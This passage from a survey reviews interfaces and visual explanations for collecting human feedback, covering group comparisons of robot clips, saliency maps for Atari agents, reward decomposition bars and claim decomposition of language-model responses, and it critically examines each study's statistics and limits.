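Kompatscher and colleagues' interface has two linked views. The *exploration view* shows the tree as a chart of concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and segments further out are progressively larger groups. Users click a segment to select that behaviour or group.

Curved lines cross the empty middle of the chart. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which the reward models disagree. Coloured lines mark comparisons the user has already made, with a gradient showing which behaviour the user preferred. The team chose a circular chart so that these lines would not cover the segments. They left the predicted rewards off the chart to avoid influencing the user.

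The *comparison view* plays videos of the two selected groups. Users can remove a clip that doesn't fit, add another, or move one to the other group. They then say which group is closer to the behaviour they want, and either pick the next two groups or ask for a suggestion.

To suggest groups, the software extends ensemble disagreement from single pairs to groups with this score:

$$s = \frac{v_{inter}}{r \, v_{intra} + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{size of the larger group}}{\text{size of the smaller group}}$$

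The term v_inter is the average disagreement among three reward models over all pairs with one behaviour from each group, and v_intra is their average disagreement over pairs within the same group. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If v_inter is 0.6 and v_intra is 0.2, then for groups of 4 and 8 behaviours, r is 2 and the score is 0.6 / (2 × 0.2) = 1.5. For groups of equal size, r is 1 and the score is 3.

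A high score therefore means that the models agree about the behaviours within each group but disagree about how the groups compare. Because the score is a ratio, it can also be high when the models disagree little about either. If v_inter is 0.06 and v_intra is 0.01, two equal groups score 6. This is twice the score in the example above, although the models disagree only a tenth as much about how the groups compare.

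### Turning one group judgement into training pairs

One judgement between a group of 4 behaviours and a group of 8 could produce 4 × 8 = 32 training pairs. Zhang and colleagues used all such pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this too, but their policies often got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the behaviour even though much better behaviour exists. They therefore draw only as many pairs as the larger group has members, here 8, and include every behaviour at least once.

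Using all the pairs could do harm partly because they come from a single decision. If the user picks the wrong group, the reward model gets 32 wrong labels instead of one. Overlapping comparisons from ranked lists similarly made Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfit.

A correct judgement that one group is better on average can still produce wrong labels for individual pairs. Suppose four behaviours are worth 9, 8, 7 and 3, and the eight behaviours in the other group are all worth 5. The first group is better on average, but 8 of the 32 possible pairs would be labelled wrongly, with the behaviour worth 3 ranked above one worth 5. Drawing fewer pairs gives such errors less weight but does not lower the expected error rate. The user can prevent these errors by removing the clip of the behaviour worth 3 before comparing the groups.

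Zhang and colleagues also saw policies get stuck, but suspected this was because the states on their map were too similar. They fixed this by starting each episode with the current policy and switching to random actions partway through. Both explanations may be right, since neither team isolated the cause.

Kompatscher and colleagues used the finished interface to teach three behaviours for which no reward function existed. A cheetah-like robot learned to stand up from 601 preferences, a two-legged walker learned the splits from 616, and a one-legged hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032. Each took 34 to 40 minutes of a person's time. The single backflip in 2017 took about 900 judgements. The newer counts are of training pairs, and each group judgement produces several pairs, so the user made far fewer than 1,032 decisions to teach the double backflip.

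### Should people or software choose the comparisons?

The radial chart lets users ignore the software's suggestions, which helps only if they choose good comparisons themselves. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. At first, most clips show it falling over. If the user only ever prefers standing to lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. The user also needs to make less obvious comparisons, such as preferring crawling forward to lying still.

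In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues tested people's choices on a simpler task, labelling images of handwritten digits. In visual-interactive labelling, people pick the items to label from a map. In active learning, software picks the items that should help the model most, such as those the model is least certain about.

In the first part of the study, 16 participants only picked which images to label, and software filled in the correct labels. With two kinds of digit, classifiers trained on 20 of these labels were 96% accurate, compared with 85% for active learning. With all ten digits, the figures were 42% and 35%, both far below the roughly 70% that the best possible choices gave. Active learning started out worse than random selection because its model had too little data to identify useful images, which is known as the cold start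 problem.

In the second part, participants did the labelling themselves for five minutes. With a lasso they produced about 450 labels on average, far more than with any other method, but active learning led to more accurate classifiers. Cleaning up large lasso selections took so long that many participants never labelled any examples of some digits. Someone judging groups of robot clips could similarly give many preferences about falling and none about walking.

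A follow-up study, *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms* (Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, 2018), turned ten strategies that participants had used into algorithms. Picking items from clusters and dense areas worked well early on, while strategies based on the classifier's current predictions did better later. A behaviour map may therefore be most useful in the first rounds of training, when the reward models' disagreement is still a poor guide. However, digits are an easy case because every image belongs to a definite class, and the first study found that people beat active learning only when the map separated the classes well.

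### What the simulated results rest on

Kompatscher and colleagues first evaluated their method with simulated users on six tasks, with five training runs per task for each method. One simulated user compared single pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement. Another compared groups chosen by the group score. The third, representing a person using the radial chart, picked groups by their true returns, the total rewards the behaviours actually earned. The table gives the average true return of the final policies.

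| Task | Single pairs | Groups chosen by score | Groups chosen by true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Choosing groups by true return beat single pairs on every task, but the gain was only about 1% in MountainCar and GridWorld. The gains were largest in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, but results there also varied widely between runs. In HalfCheetah the standard deviation was 1,583, more than the average return.

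To combine the tasks, the team put the returns on a common scale. On this scale, choosing groups by true return did 69.34% better than single pairs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). Choosing groups by score did 41.3% better, which was not significant. These percentages appear to be differences on the common scale, not ratios, because the reported gap between the two group methods, 28.04, is exactly 69.34 − 41.3. The 69.34% figure therefore doesn't mean that the robots earned 69% more reward.

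The simulated user also knew the true return of every group and used this to spread its comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good. A real person would have to watch clips to find groups that cover this range. The simulation therefore gives an idea of what the interface could achieve if people explored it almost perfectly.

Part of the gain could also come from more training data. Single pairs produced 400 preferences on average, compared with 690 for groups chosen by true return and 1,209 for groups chosen by score. The team therefore repeated the experiment with equal numbers of preferences. Groups chosen by true return averaged 0.920 on the common scale and single pairs averaged 0.582, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.078). Groups chosen by score averaged −0.003, significantly worse than single pairs.

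When software picked the groups, judging in groups thus made each preference less useful, and the larger number of preferences had made up for this. With equal numbers of preferences, the advantage came from choosing the right groups, the part of the simulation that relied on knowing the true returns. Kompatscher and colleagues call equal numbers unrealistic because group comparison is meant to produce more preferences in the same time. The objection is fair if the user's time is the main constraint, but then the method needs to be tested with real people.

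### Ten experts with both interfaces

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both interfaces in the hopper task. After half an hour of practice, they gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, and half started with each one. The team told them to reward movement to the right and to use height only to break ties. For the radial chart, the team also asked them to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

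The experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the radial chart than with single pairs, and a smaller share of them were wrong according to the true reward (10.8% compared with 12.8%). For every 100 preferences from single pairs, about 87 of them correct, the chart produced about 187, about 167 of them correct. These are again counts of training pairs rather than decisions. If each group judgement produced four pairs on average, the experts would have made fewer than half as many decisions with the chart as with single pairs.

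The final policies averaged a return of 1,043 with the radial chart, 60.9% higher than the 648 with single pairs. The chart led to the better policy for seven of the ten experts and produced the four best policies overall. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because the sample was small. The result is encouraging because real people chose the groups, but it covers a single task with a clearly stated goal. People with vaguer goals might find it harder to choose between groups.

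A news item from the Finnish research centre FCAI, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, describes the study less carefully. It says the research improves a popular method for fine-tuning AI models by 60%. The closest figure in the paper is 60.9%, from the expert study. All the agents were simulated, and none was a language model.

### Mental effort and the size of the map

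The experts rated the radial chart as more efficient and more useful than single pairs, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best policy said that the chart allowed more comparisons and better choices of video, but was "more cognitively demanding". Another found the chart inefficient because single pairs offer only three options. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that the chart lets a careless user give a lot of bad feedback quickly.

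Kompatscher and colleagues advise showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round and doubt that the radial design would work for very large collections, such as the outputs of language models. Zhang and colleagues showed ten times as many items, but each was a still image that people could take in at a glance. In the radial chart, users can't see how a group behaves until they select that group. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest showing a few representative clips for each group, and one expert asked for a preview when the mouse passes over a segment.

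## Visual explanations drawn over an agent's behaviour

Summaries and maps help evaluators find the right clip, but a clip shows only what an agent did. Two agents can make the same moves for different reasons, and the difference may matter only when the situation changes. Some displays therefore add information from inside the agent. A saliency map colours the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output, and reward bars show what the agent expects to gain from an action. Evaluators can also mark the important parts of the picture themselves, as input to the learning algorithm.

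### How blurring a frame produces a saliency map

Perturbation methods change a small part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a version for agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen:

1. Software takes the current frame, which measures 80 by 80 pixels, and blurs one small patch.
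2. The network computes its output for both the original frame and the blurred one.
3. The software records the size of the difference as the saliency of that patch.
4. It restores the frame and blurs the next patch, five pixels further on. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 measurements per frame.
5. It colours the frame according to the results, with blue for effects on the choice of action and red for effects on the agent's estimate of its future reward.

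This formula describes the blur:

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

Here I_t is the original frame at time t, B_t is a copy blurred all over, and I′_t is the frame blurred only near the point (i, j). The mask M_ij is strongest at that point and fades to zero around it, and ⊙ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain. Covering it with a grey square would add new edges, and the network might react to those instead.

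The saliency of the point is then:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here π_u is the network's raw scores for the possible actions, I_{1:t} is all frames so far, and I′ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred. Suppose an agent scores three actions at 2, 0.5 and −1, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.5, 1.5 and −1. The differences are 1.5, −1 and 0, so the saliency is ½ × (2.25 + 1 + 0), or about 1.6. If blurring an empty corner changes only the second score, to 0.4, the saliency there is 0.005.

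Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because these gave sharper maps than action probabilities, but a bright patch on such a map doesn't always mark something that affects the agent's behaviour. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, almost as high as for the ball, yet the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

### Exposing an agent that relies on hints

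To test their maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that played well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" that encoded an expert agent's most likely move to the top of each frame, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents had the same training but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the team couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

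The team then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball. The students watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
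| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

The study had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may explain part of the change. Hint pixels are also an easy case because they have no role in the game, which makes any saliency on them suspicious. Saliency usually falls on things that could matter, such as a ball or an enemy, and viewers have to guess how the agent uses them.

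### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three typical claims in versions of Atari games that let them edit the game state, so they could move an object within the game, whereas blurring produces pictures that never occur in real play.

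One test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so a viewer might conclude that the agent uses the score to keep its place along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

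These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern throughout. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.274 and was significant for only one of the four changes. The agent depended on the score somehow, since changing it affected play, but the saliency map couldn't show how because it looked much the same whether a change did a little harm or a lot.

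In another test, enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. However, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer barely changed their saliency.

The last test looked at tunnels in Breakout, which are gaps in the wall of bricks that let the ball reach the top. Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted saliency around a tunnel as evidence that their agent had learned the value of tunnelling. Atrey and colleagues found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks to one side and grew when they shifted them to the other, so it depended on where the tunnel was. They tested a different agent, which they had trained themselves, so the result doesn't refute the earlier claim, but it shows that high saliency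 on a tunnel is weak evidence for it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. An example from Greydanus and colleagues fits this conclusion. Their Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed little saliency on the ghosts. This led the team to check the reward function, where they found that the agents received zero for being caught instead of a penalty, which is a likely cause of the behaviour.

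### Predicting an agent's moves and goals

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) measure the saliency of whole objects instead of patches. They paint over one object at a time with the background colour and subtract the new action value from the original. If an action is worth 8 with a ghost present and 12 without it, the ghost's saliency is 8 − 12 = −4. The sign shows whether an object makes the action look better or worse. The measure used by Greydanus and colleagues can't show this because it is squared.

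Forty people watched clips of an agent playing Pac-Man and predicted what it would do next. Each clip stopped just before an important move. After the clip, half the people saw its last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and half saw them as object saliency maps. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference.

Results differed greatly between situations, which the averages don't show. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some dots. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The saliency maps left out the walls and didn't show clearly what each object was, so the saliency group matched the screenshot group with less information about the game. Iyer and colleagues didn't test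 a display that combined the maps with the screenshots.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked which of the four goals the agent had.

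Participants shown a saliency map identified the agent's goal 22.5% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing (25%). Accuracy was only 28.7% with a sentence describing the agent's next action, but 53.0% with a video of the agent acting in a similar situation. For each of the four goals, the most common answer with a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people think matter for a given goal differ from those the network relies on. The comparison puts saliency maps at a disadvantage, because a map of one decision contains little information about a long-term goal. But people debugging an agent often need to know its goal, and a plain video was much better for this.

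Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how accurately they used it.

### Measuring saliency throughout training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) turn saliency maps into numbers rather than asking people to interpret a few coloured frames. Their software adds up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball, and averages the total over a set of frames. It repeats this during training with the same frames, so any change must come from the network. The team calls the resulting curves attention trajectories.

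In Breakout, saliency initially shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle for agents trained with each of four standard algorithms. Later, about 60% of saliency was on the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN reached about the same final score as A2C and PPO, so this difference would not have been apparent from its score alone.

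Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks to test whether the difference mattered. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent.

The method also revealed a side effect of a reward function. The team built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned the agent nothing. Trained agents still showed some saliency on this ball, and they sometimes went for it in trials where they could reach only one ball.

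Atrey and colleagues found that most claims about saliency lacked these checks. But the checks only cover objects that someone has defined in advance, and they can miss relations between objects, such as the distance between a player and an enemy. Beylier and colleagues also didn't test whether their curves help evaluators judge agents.

### Bars for each part of the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain or lose by each action. Designers divide the reward into types, such as points for hitting enemies and penalties for hitting friends. The agent learns a separate action value for each type c and picks the action with the highest total:

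$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent values attacking a fort at 120 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to friends, a total of 90. It values attacking a tank at 70 and −5, a total of 65. The totals show only that the agent prefers the fort. With a bar for each type of damage, a viewer can also see that the agent accepts more damage to its friends in return for more damage to its enemies.

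*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these bars on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game and predicted each move before seeing it. They then saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

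Only the group that saw both displays scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also helped some people find a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting its friends, even for actions that attacked enemies. It had learned these predictions while still making random moves, some of which hit friends. All eight participants who noticed the problem had seen the bars.

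However, more information didn't always help people predict the next move. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for explanations when they need them.

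### Combining reward bars with policy summaries

Reward bars explain single decisions, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested HIGHLIGHTS as a way to choose them. Participants saw situations from each agent's play, selected either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random and shown as short videos or as still images with reward bars. They then judged which goals the agent prioritised, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

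The bars significantly improved people's judgements in a driving task with 127 participants and in Pac-Man with 159. HIGHLIGHTS videos beat randomly chosen videos only in Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with the bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with the bars and random situations, and 18% to 26% with videos alone.

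The task suited the bars, since they come close to showing the answer. The study also compared bars on still images with videos without bars, so the format may have affected the results. Participants who saw the bars did better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but were no more confident or satisfied.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) proposes also showing when an agent expects each part of its reward. Towers and colleagues tested a related display that used a chart and text to describe the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps. Participants identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time. Most of the gain over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards.

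Reward bars work only if designers can split the reward into parts that people understand. This is a problem for RLHF, where a reward model trained on overall comparisons produces a single score. Developers would need another source of information about the parts, such as separate judgements of speed and safety.

### Letting evaluators mark what matters

An evaluator who approves when a self-driving car brakes could also mark the stop sign that made braking the right choice. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called EXPAND that learns from both the verdict and the mark:

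1. A trainer watches a replay of the agent and labels its actions as good or bad.
2. The trainer marks the relevant objects with boxes. Software detects and tracks objects automatically, so the trainer mostly has to remove irrelevant boxes.
3. The software makes several copies of each labelled frame and blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts.
4. The network trains on the verdict with both the original frame and the copies. It also receives a penalty if its action values change when the background is blurred.

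The penalty is the average change over all g copies and all actions in the set A:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\lvert Q(s,a) - Q(f_i(s),a)\rvert$$

In this formula, f_i(s) is the i-th blurred copy of state s. If blurring the background changes the values of two actions from 5 and 2 to 3 and 2, the penalty for that copy is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of a frame to find out which ones affected the network, whereas Guan and colleagues blurred them to train the network to ignore the parts that people consider irrelevant. So if the trainer forgets to mark a hazard, the method trains the agent to ignore it.

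The main results come from a simulated teacher, in which trained agents supplied the verdicts and hand-written rules marked the relevant regions. In a simple taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy with 35% less feedback. In the driving game Enduro, it reached a certain score after 80,000 samples of play, while an earlier method that used verdicts without marks needed 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than verdicts alone. In all these tests, the learning agents also used the game's own reward.

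Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND with human trainers only in Enduro, with three training runs per method. In at most 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 verdicts when they also made marks, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without marks. Agents trained with marks still did significantly better. This suggests that marks are worth the extra effort, but the test was small, and the game was one where software could detect the relevant objects.

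Results also depend on how the algorithm uses the marks. Guan and colleagues tried training the network to make its saliency map match the teacher's boxes, but this produced no usable policy in any of the five games. They also trained a second network to predict the boxes for new frames and hid everything outside them, which helped only in Pong. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform for collecting several types of human feedback, describes a similar approach in which the predicted map either filters the picture or goes to the policy as an extra input. The second option leaves the original picture intact if the prediction is wrong.

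*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) applies the idea to pairwise comparisons. Besides choosing a clip, the evaluator marks the time steps that decided the choice. Training then encourages the reward model to have high saliency at those steps. Marking moments instead of regions also works for robots whose sensor readings people can't easily interpret.

With 700 comparisons from an error-free simulated teacher, agents trained with marks learned faster on average than agents trained without them in all three robot tasks, but the difference was clear only for the one-legged hopper. Both groups eventually reached the same reward. Some gains remained when the simulated teacher made mistakes.

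The simulated teacher produced its marks by applying a saliency method to a trained policy. The results therefore show that a reward model can learn from another network's saliency, but people may consider different moments decisive. Karalus acknowledges that marking steps takes more mental effort than choosing a clip. A simulated teacher can't show whether the faster learning makes up for the extra time people would spend on each comparison.

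## Breaking long model responses into comparable claims

A person can judge a language model's response without a video or a saliency map, but comparing two long responses is hard. An evaluator has to read both, remember the first while reading the second, and work out which passages deal with the same point. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) presents an interface meant to help with all three tasks. It splits each response into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one piece of information, and shows which claims in the two responses match.

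### How people read two responses

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 crowdworkers as they asked language models about topics of their choice. In some sessions the workers judged one response at a time, and in others they chose between two side by side. About every 0.1 seconds, the website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

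On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of a response. They reached the end of short responses quickly and reread parts of them. In long responses they moved more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. They also read the left response faster than the right one. Individuals differed a lot, and some barely read the response. Webcam tracking is imprecise, though, so some of the irregular eye movements may be noise.

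These records helped predict which response a worker would choose. Programs given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and adding gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64%. The mouse data were more useful than the gaze data, partly because people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll through a long response.

Workers were more likely to prefer a response if they had read further into it. Chang and colleagues think this is because people tend to finish reading responses they like. But some workers may have preferred a response because they had read more of it. If so, moving a good point from the last paragraph to the first could change which response they prefer.

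The team also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. An automatic judge scored the models' responses on a ten-point scale before and after this training. Scores rose by 0.12 points when the predictions were based on text alone, and by 0.35 points with mouse data. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate.

### From sentences to linked claims

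Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. Response A is "Go to bed at the same time each night and avoid coffee after lunch. Many people have trouble sleeping." Response B is "Don't drink coffee in the afternoon, and keep your bedroom dark." DxHF would process them like this:

1. Software cuts each response into sentences, and the language model GPT-4o breaks each sentence into claims. Its instructions are designed to keep it to the words of the original.
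2. A second model reads the question together with each claim and scores the claim's relevance from 0 to 1. The interface shows the score as opacity, so less relevant claims appear in lighter grey.
3. A third model turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software links claims from the two responses if their embeddings are similar.
4. GPT-4o writes a keyword for each link.

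The result might look like this, with invented scores:

| Response | Claim | Relevance | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go to bed at the same time each night | 0.9 | none |
| A | Avoid coffee after lunch | 0.8 | Coffee |
| A | Many people have trouble sleeping | 0.2 | none |
| B | Don't drink coffee in the afternoon | 0.8 | Coffee |
| B | Keep your bedroom dark | 0.7 | none |

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

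$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If the two coffee claims had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. Two claims with high similarity are about the same thing but may still disagree. "Avoid coffee after lunch" could also be linked to "Coffee after lunch does no harm", so evaluators still have to read both claims.

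Evaluators first see the two plain texts. Clicking a "decompose" button moves the texts to the sides of the screen and shows the claims between them, in their original order, with the keywords in the middle. Pointing at a keyword highlights the linked claims and the matching passages in the original texts. Another button sorts the claims by relevance.

### What splitting a text can lose

GPT-4o sometimes adds or changes words. Shi and colleagues write that this doesn't significantly affect the comparison, but they don't report how often it happens.

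Claims can also mislead even when every word comes from the original. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" becomes "He has written two short films" and "He has directed two short films". Someone who reads only the claims might think there were four films. In another example, which the team gives GPT-4o to imitate, the original sentence is about why drivers need to pay attention. The claims leave out its opening words, "That's why", which connect it to a reason. An evaluator could therefore miss a faulty argument made up of true statements.

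The grey shading carries a similar risk. If someone asks how to take a medicine, the relevance model might give a low score to a warning about side effects because the question wasn't about them.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is not well suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which depend on the whole text. One participant saw the danger that "you do not read the text as a whole".

### The simulated evaluators

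Shi and colleagues first tested the method with simulated evaluators on 50 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They chose responses of at least five sentences and left out pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 30 words. In the baseline, GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of each whole response from 0 to 1. In three other versions, it scored the claims separately and the software combined the scores. The logistic formula with the rationality coefficient β then turned the two responses' total scores into a choice.

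When β was below 2, all three versions with claims matched the dataset's labels more often than the baseline did. The version that used both relevance and links was the most accurate at every value of β. The benefit of splitting responses into claims levelled off when β was above 3. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that splitting helps most when evaluators are uncertain.

However, the paper is unclear about how the software combined the scores. The text describes an average over a response's claims, but the formula is a sum:

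$$s(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_i^a)$$

Here c is a claim in response A and N is the number of claims. A sum favours responses with more claims. Suppose the helpfulness scores in the sleep example equal the relevance scores in the table. Response A's sum is then 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.9 and response B's is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so A wins. With averages, B wins by 0.75 to 0.63. The remark that many people have trouble sleeping increases A's sum but lowers its average below B's. Leaving out pairs with very different lengths reduces the advantage that a sum gives to responses with more claims, but doesn't remove it, because two texts of equal length can contain different numbers of claims.

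A sum also increases the differences between scores. Suppose two responses have ten claims each, and every claim in one scores 0.1 higher than its counterpart in the other. The averages differ by 0.1 and the sums by 1. At β = 1, the simulated evaluator would pick the better response 52% of the time with averages and 73% with sums. Using sums here has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. If the team's code used sums, some of the gain at low β, and the plateau above β = 3, could come from this change of scale instead of from splitting the text.

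### 160 crowdworkers and ten pairs

The study with real people doesn't depend on that formula. Each of 160 crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in ten pairs, five shown as plain text and five with DxHF. Accuracy was 61.6% with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029). Among the 138 participants who had not given the highest rating for certainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006).

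DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each judgement. Its 4.7-point gain in accuracy is about one more correct answer in every 21 judgements, so each additional correct answer took a little over six minutes of extra time. Participants might also have done better with plain text if they had spent the extra 18 seconds rereading it.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the HH-RLHF label, which records a crowdworker's preference. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so careful evaluators could often disagree with the label for good reasons. The study used only ten pairs, so one doubtful label would affect a tenth of the judgements. The team removed questions that need professional knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal.

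The significance test compares participants' results with the two interfaces, so it supports the conclusion that other people would also do better with DxHF on these ten pairs. It is weaker evidence about other pairs, especially the long or technical ones that the interface seems most useful for. Several participants said they would use DxHF for complex questions and plain text for simple ones.

In a further study, 36 people compared the full interface with a version without links and a version without relevance shading. They rated the full interface the most useful. They judged 66.7% of pairs correctly with it, compared with 65.7% without links and 63% without shading. Each person judged three pairs with each version, for a total of 108 judgements per version. People therefore made only one more correct judgement with the full interface than without links (72 compared with 71), which is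 not evidence that the links improve accuracy.

### Marking how consistent a claim is

Atomic claims can also help people check a single response. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) shows users how consistently a model repeats each claim when it answers the same prompt several times. For a claim such as "Rodrigo is Spanish", the system writes the question "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" and looks for answers in the other responses. It then groups answers with the same meaning. A small bar above the keyword "Spanish" in the original text shows what share of the responses support, contradict or don't mention the claim.

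A model can repeat the same outdated fact every time, so a consistent claim may still be false. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and one participant reported seeing models "confidently making errors".

Ten people used the system to check a short biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. They rated it 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but their confidence while using it was only 4.6. The team didn't measure how many factual errors people found or how often they removed true statements.

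Participants interpreted the same marks in different ways. One wanted to delete any claim missing from most of the other responses, while another would accept details as long as nothing contradicted them. Some made doubtful claims vaguer, for instance by changing "2007" to "2000s". One participant kept a claim because it seemed to make sense, even though no other response supported it.

RELIC also has a separate list of claims, but four of the ten participants said they rarely used it. One said the highlighted text took almost all their attention. This matters for DxHF, which relies on such lists. Marking claims in the original text keeps them in context but doesn't put matching claims from two responses side by side.

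### Showing dozens of responses at once

Two responses are too few to show how much a model's answers vary. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that displays many responses in full. One view arranges the responses in a grid and gives the same colour to sentences with similar wording and position. Another view lists these sentences under each other and greys out repeated words. Users can also highlight exact matches or the most distinctive words in each response.

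In a study with 24 students, the interface made no significant difference when they chose and edited one of nine drafts of an email, since they could read all nine. When they compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they noted significantly more differences with the interface than with a plain list. However, they also worked longer with it (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8), and people who worked longer found more differences. The team counted the differences that students wrote down, which doesn't show how many were real.

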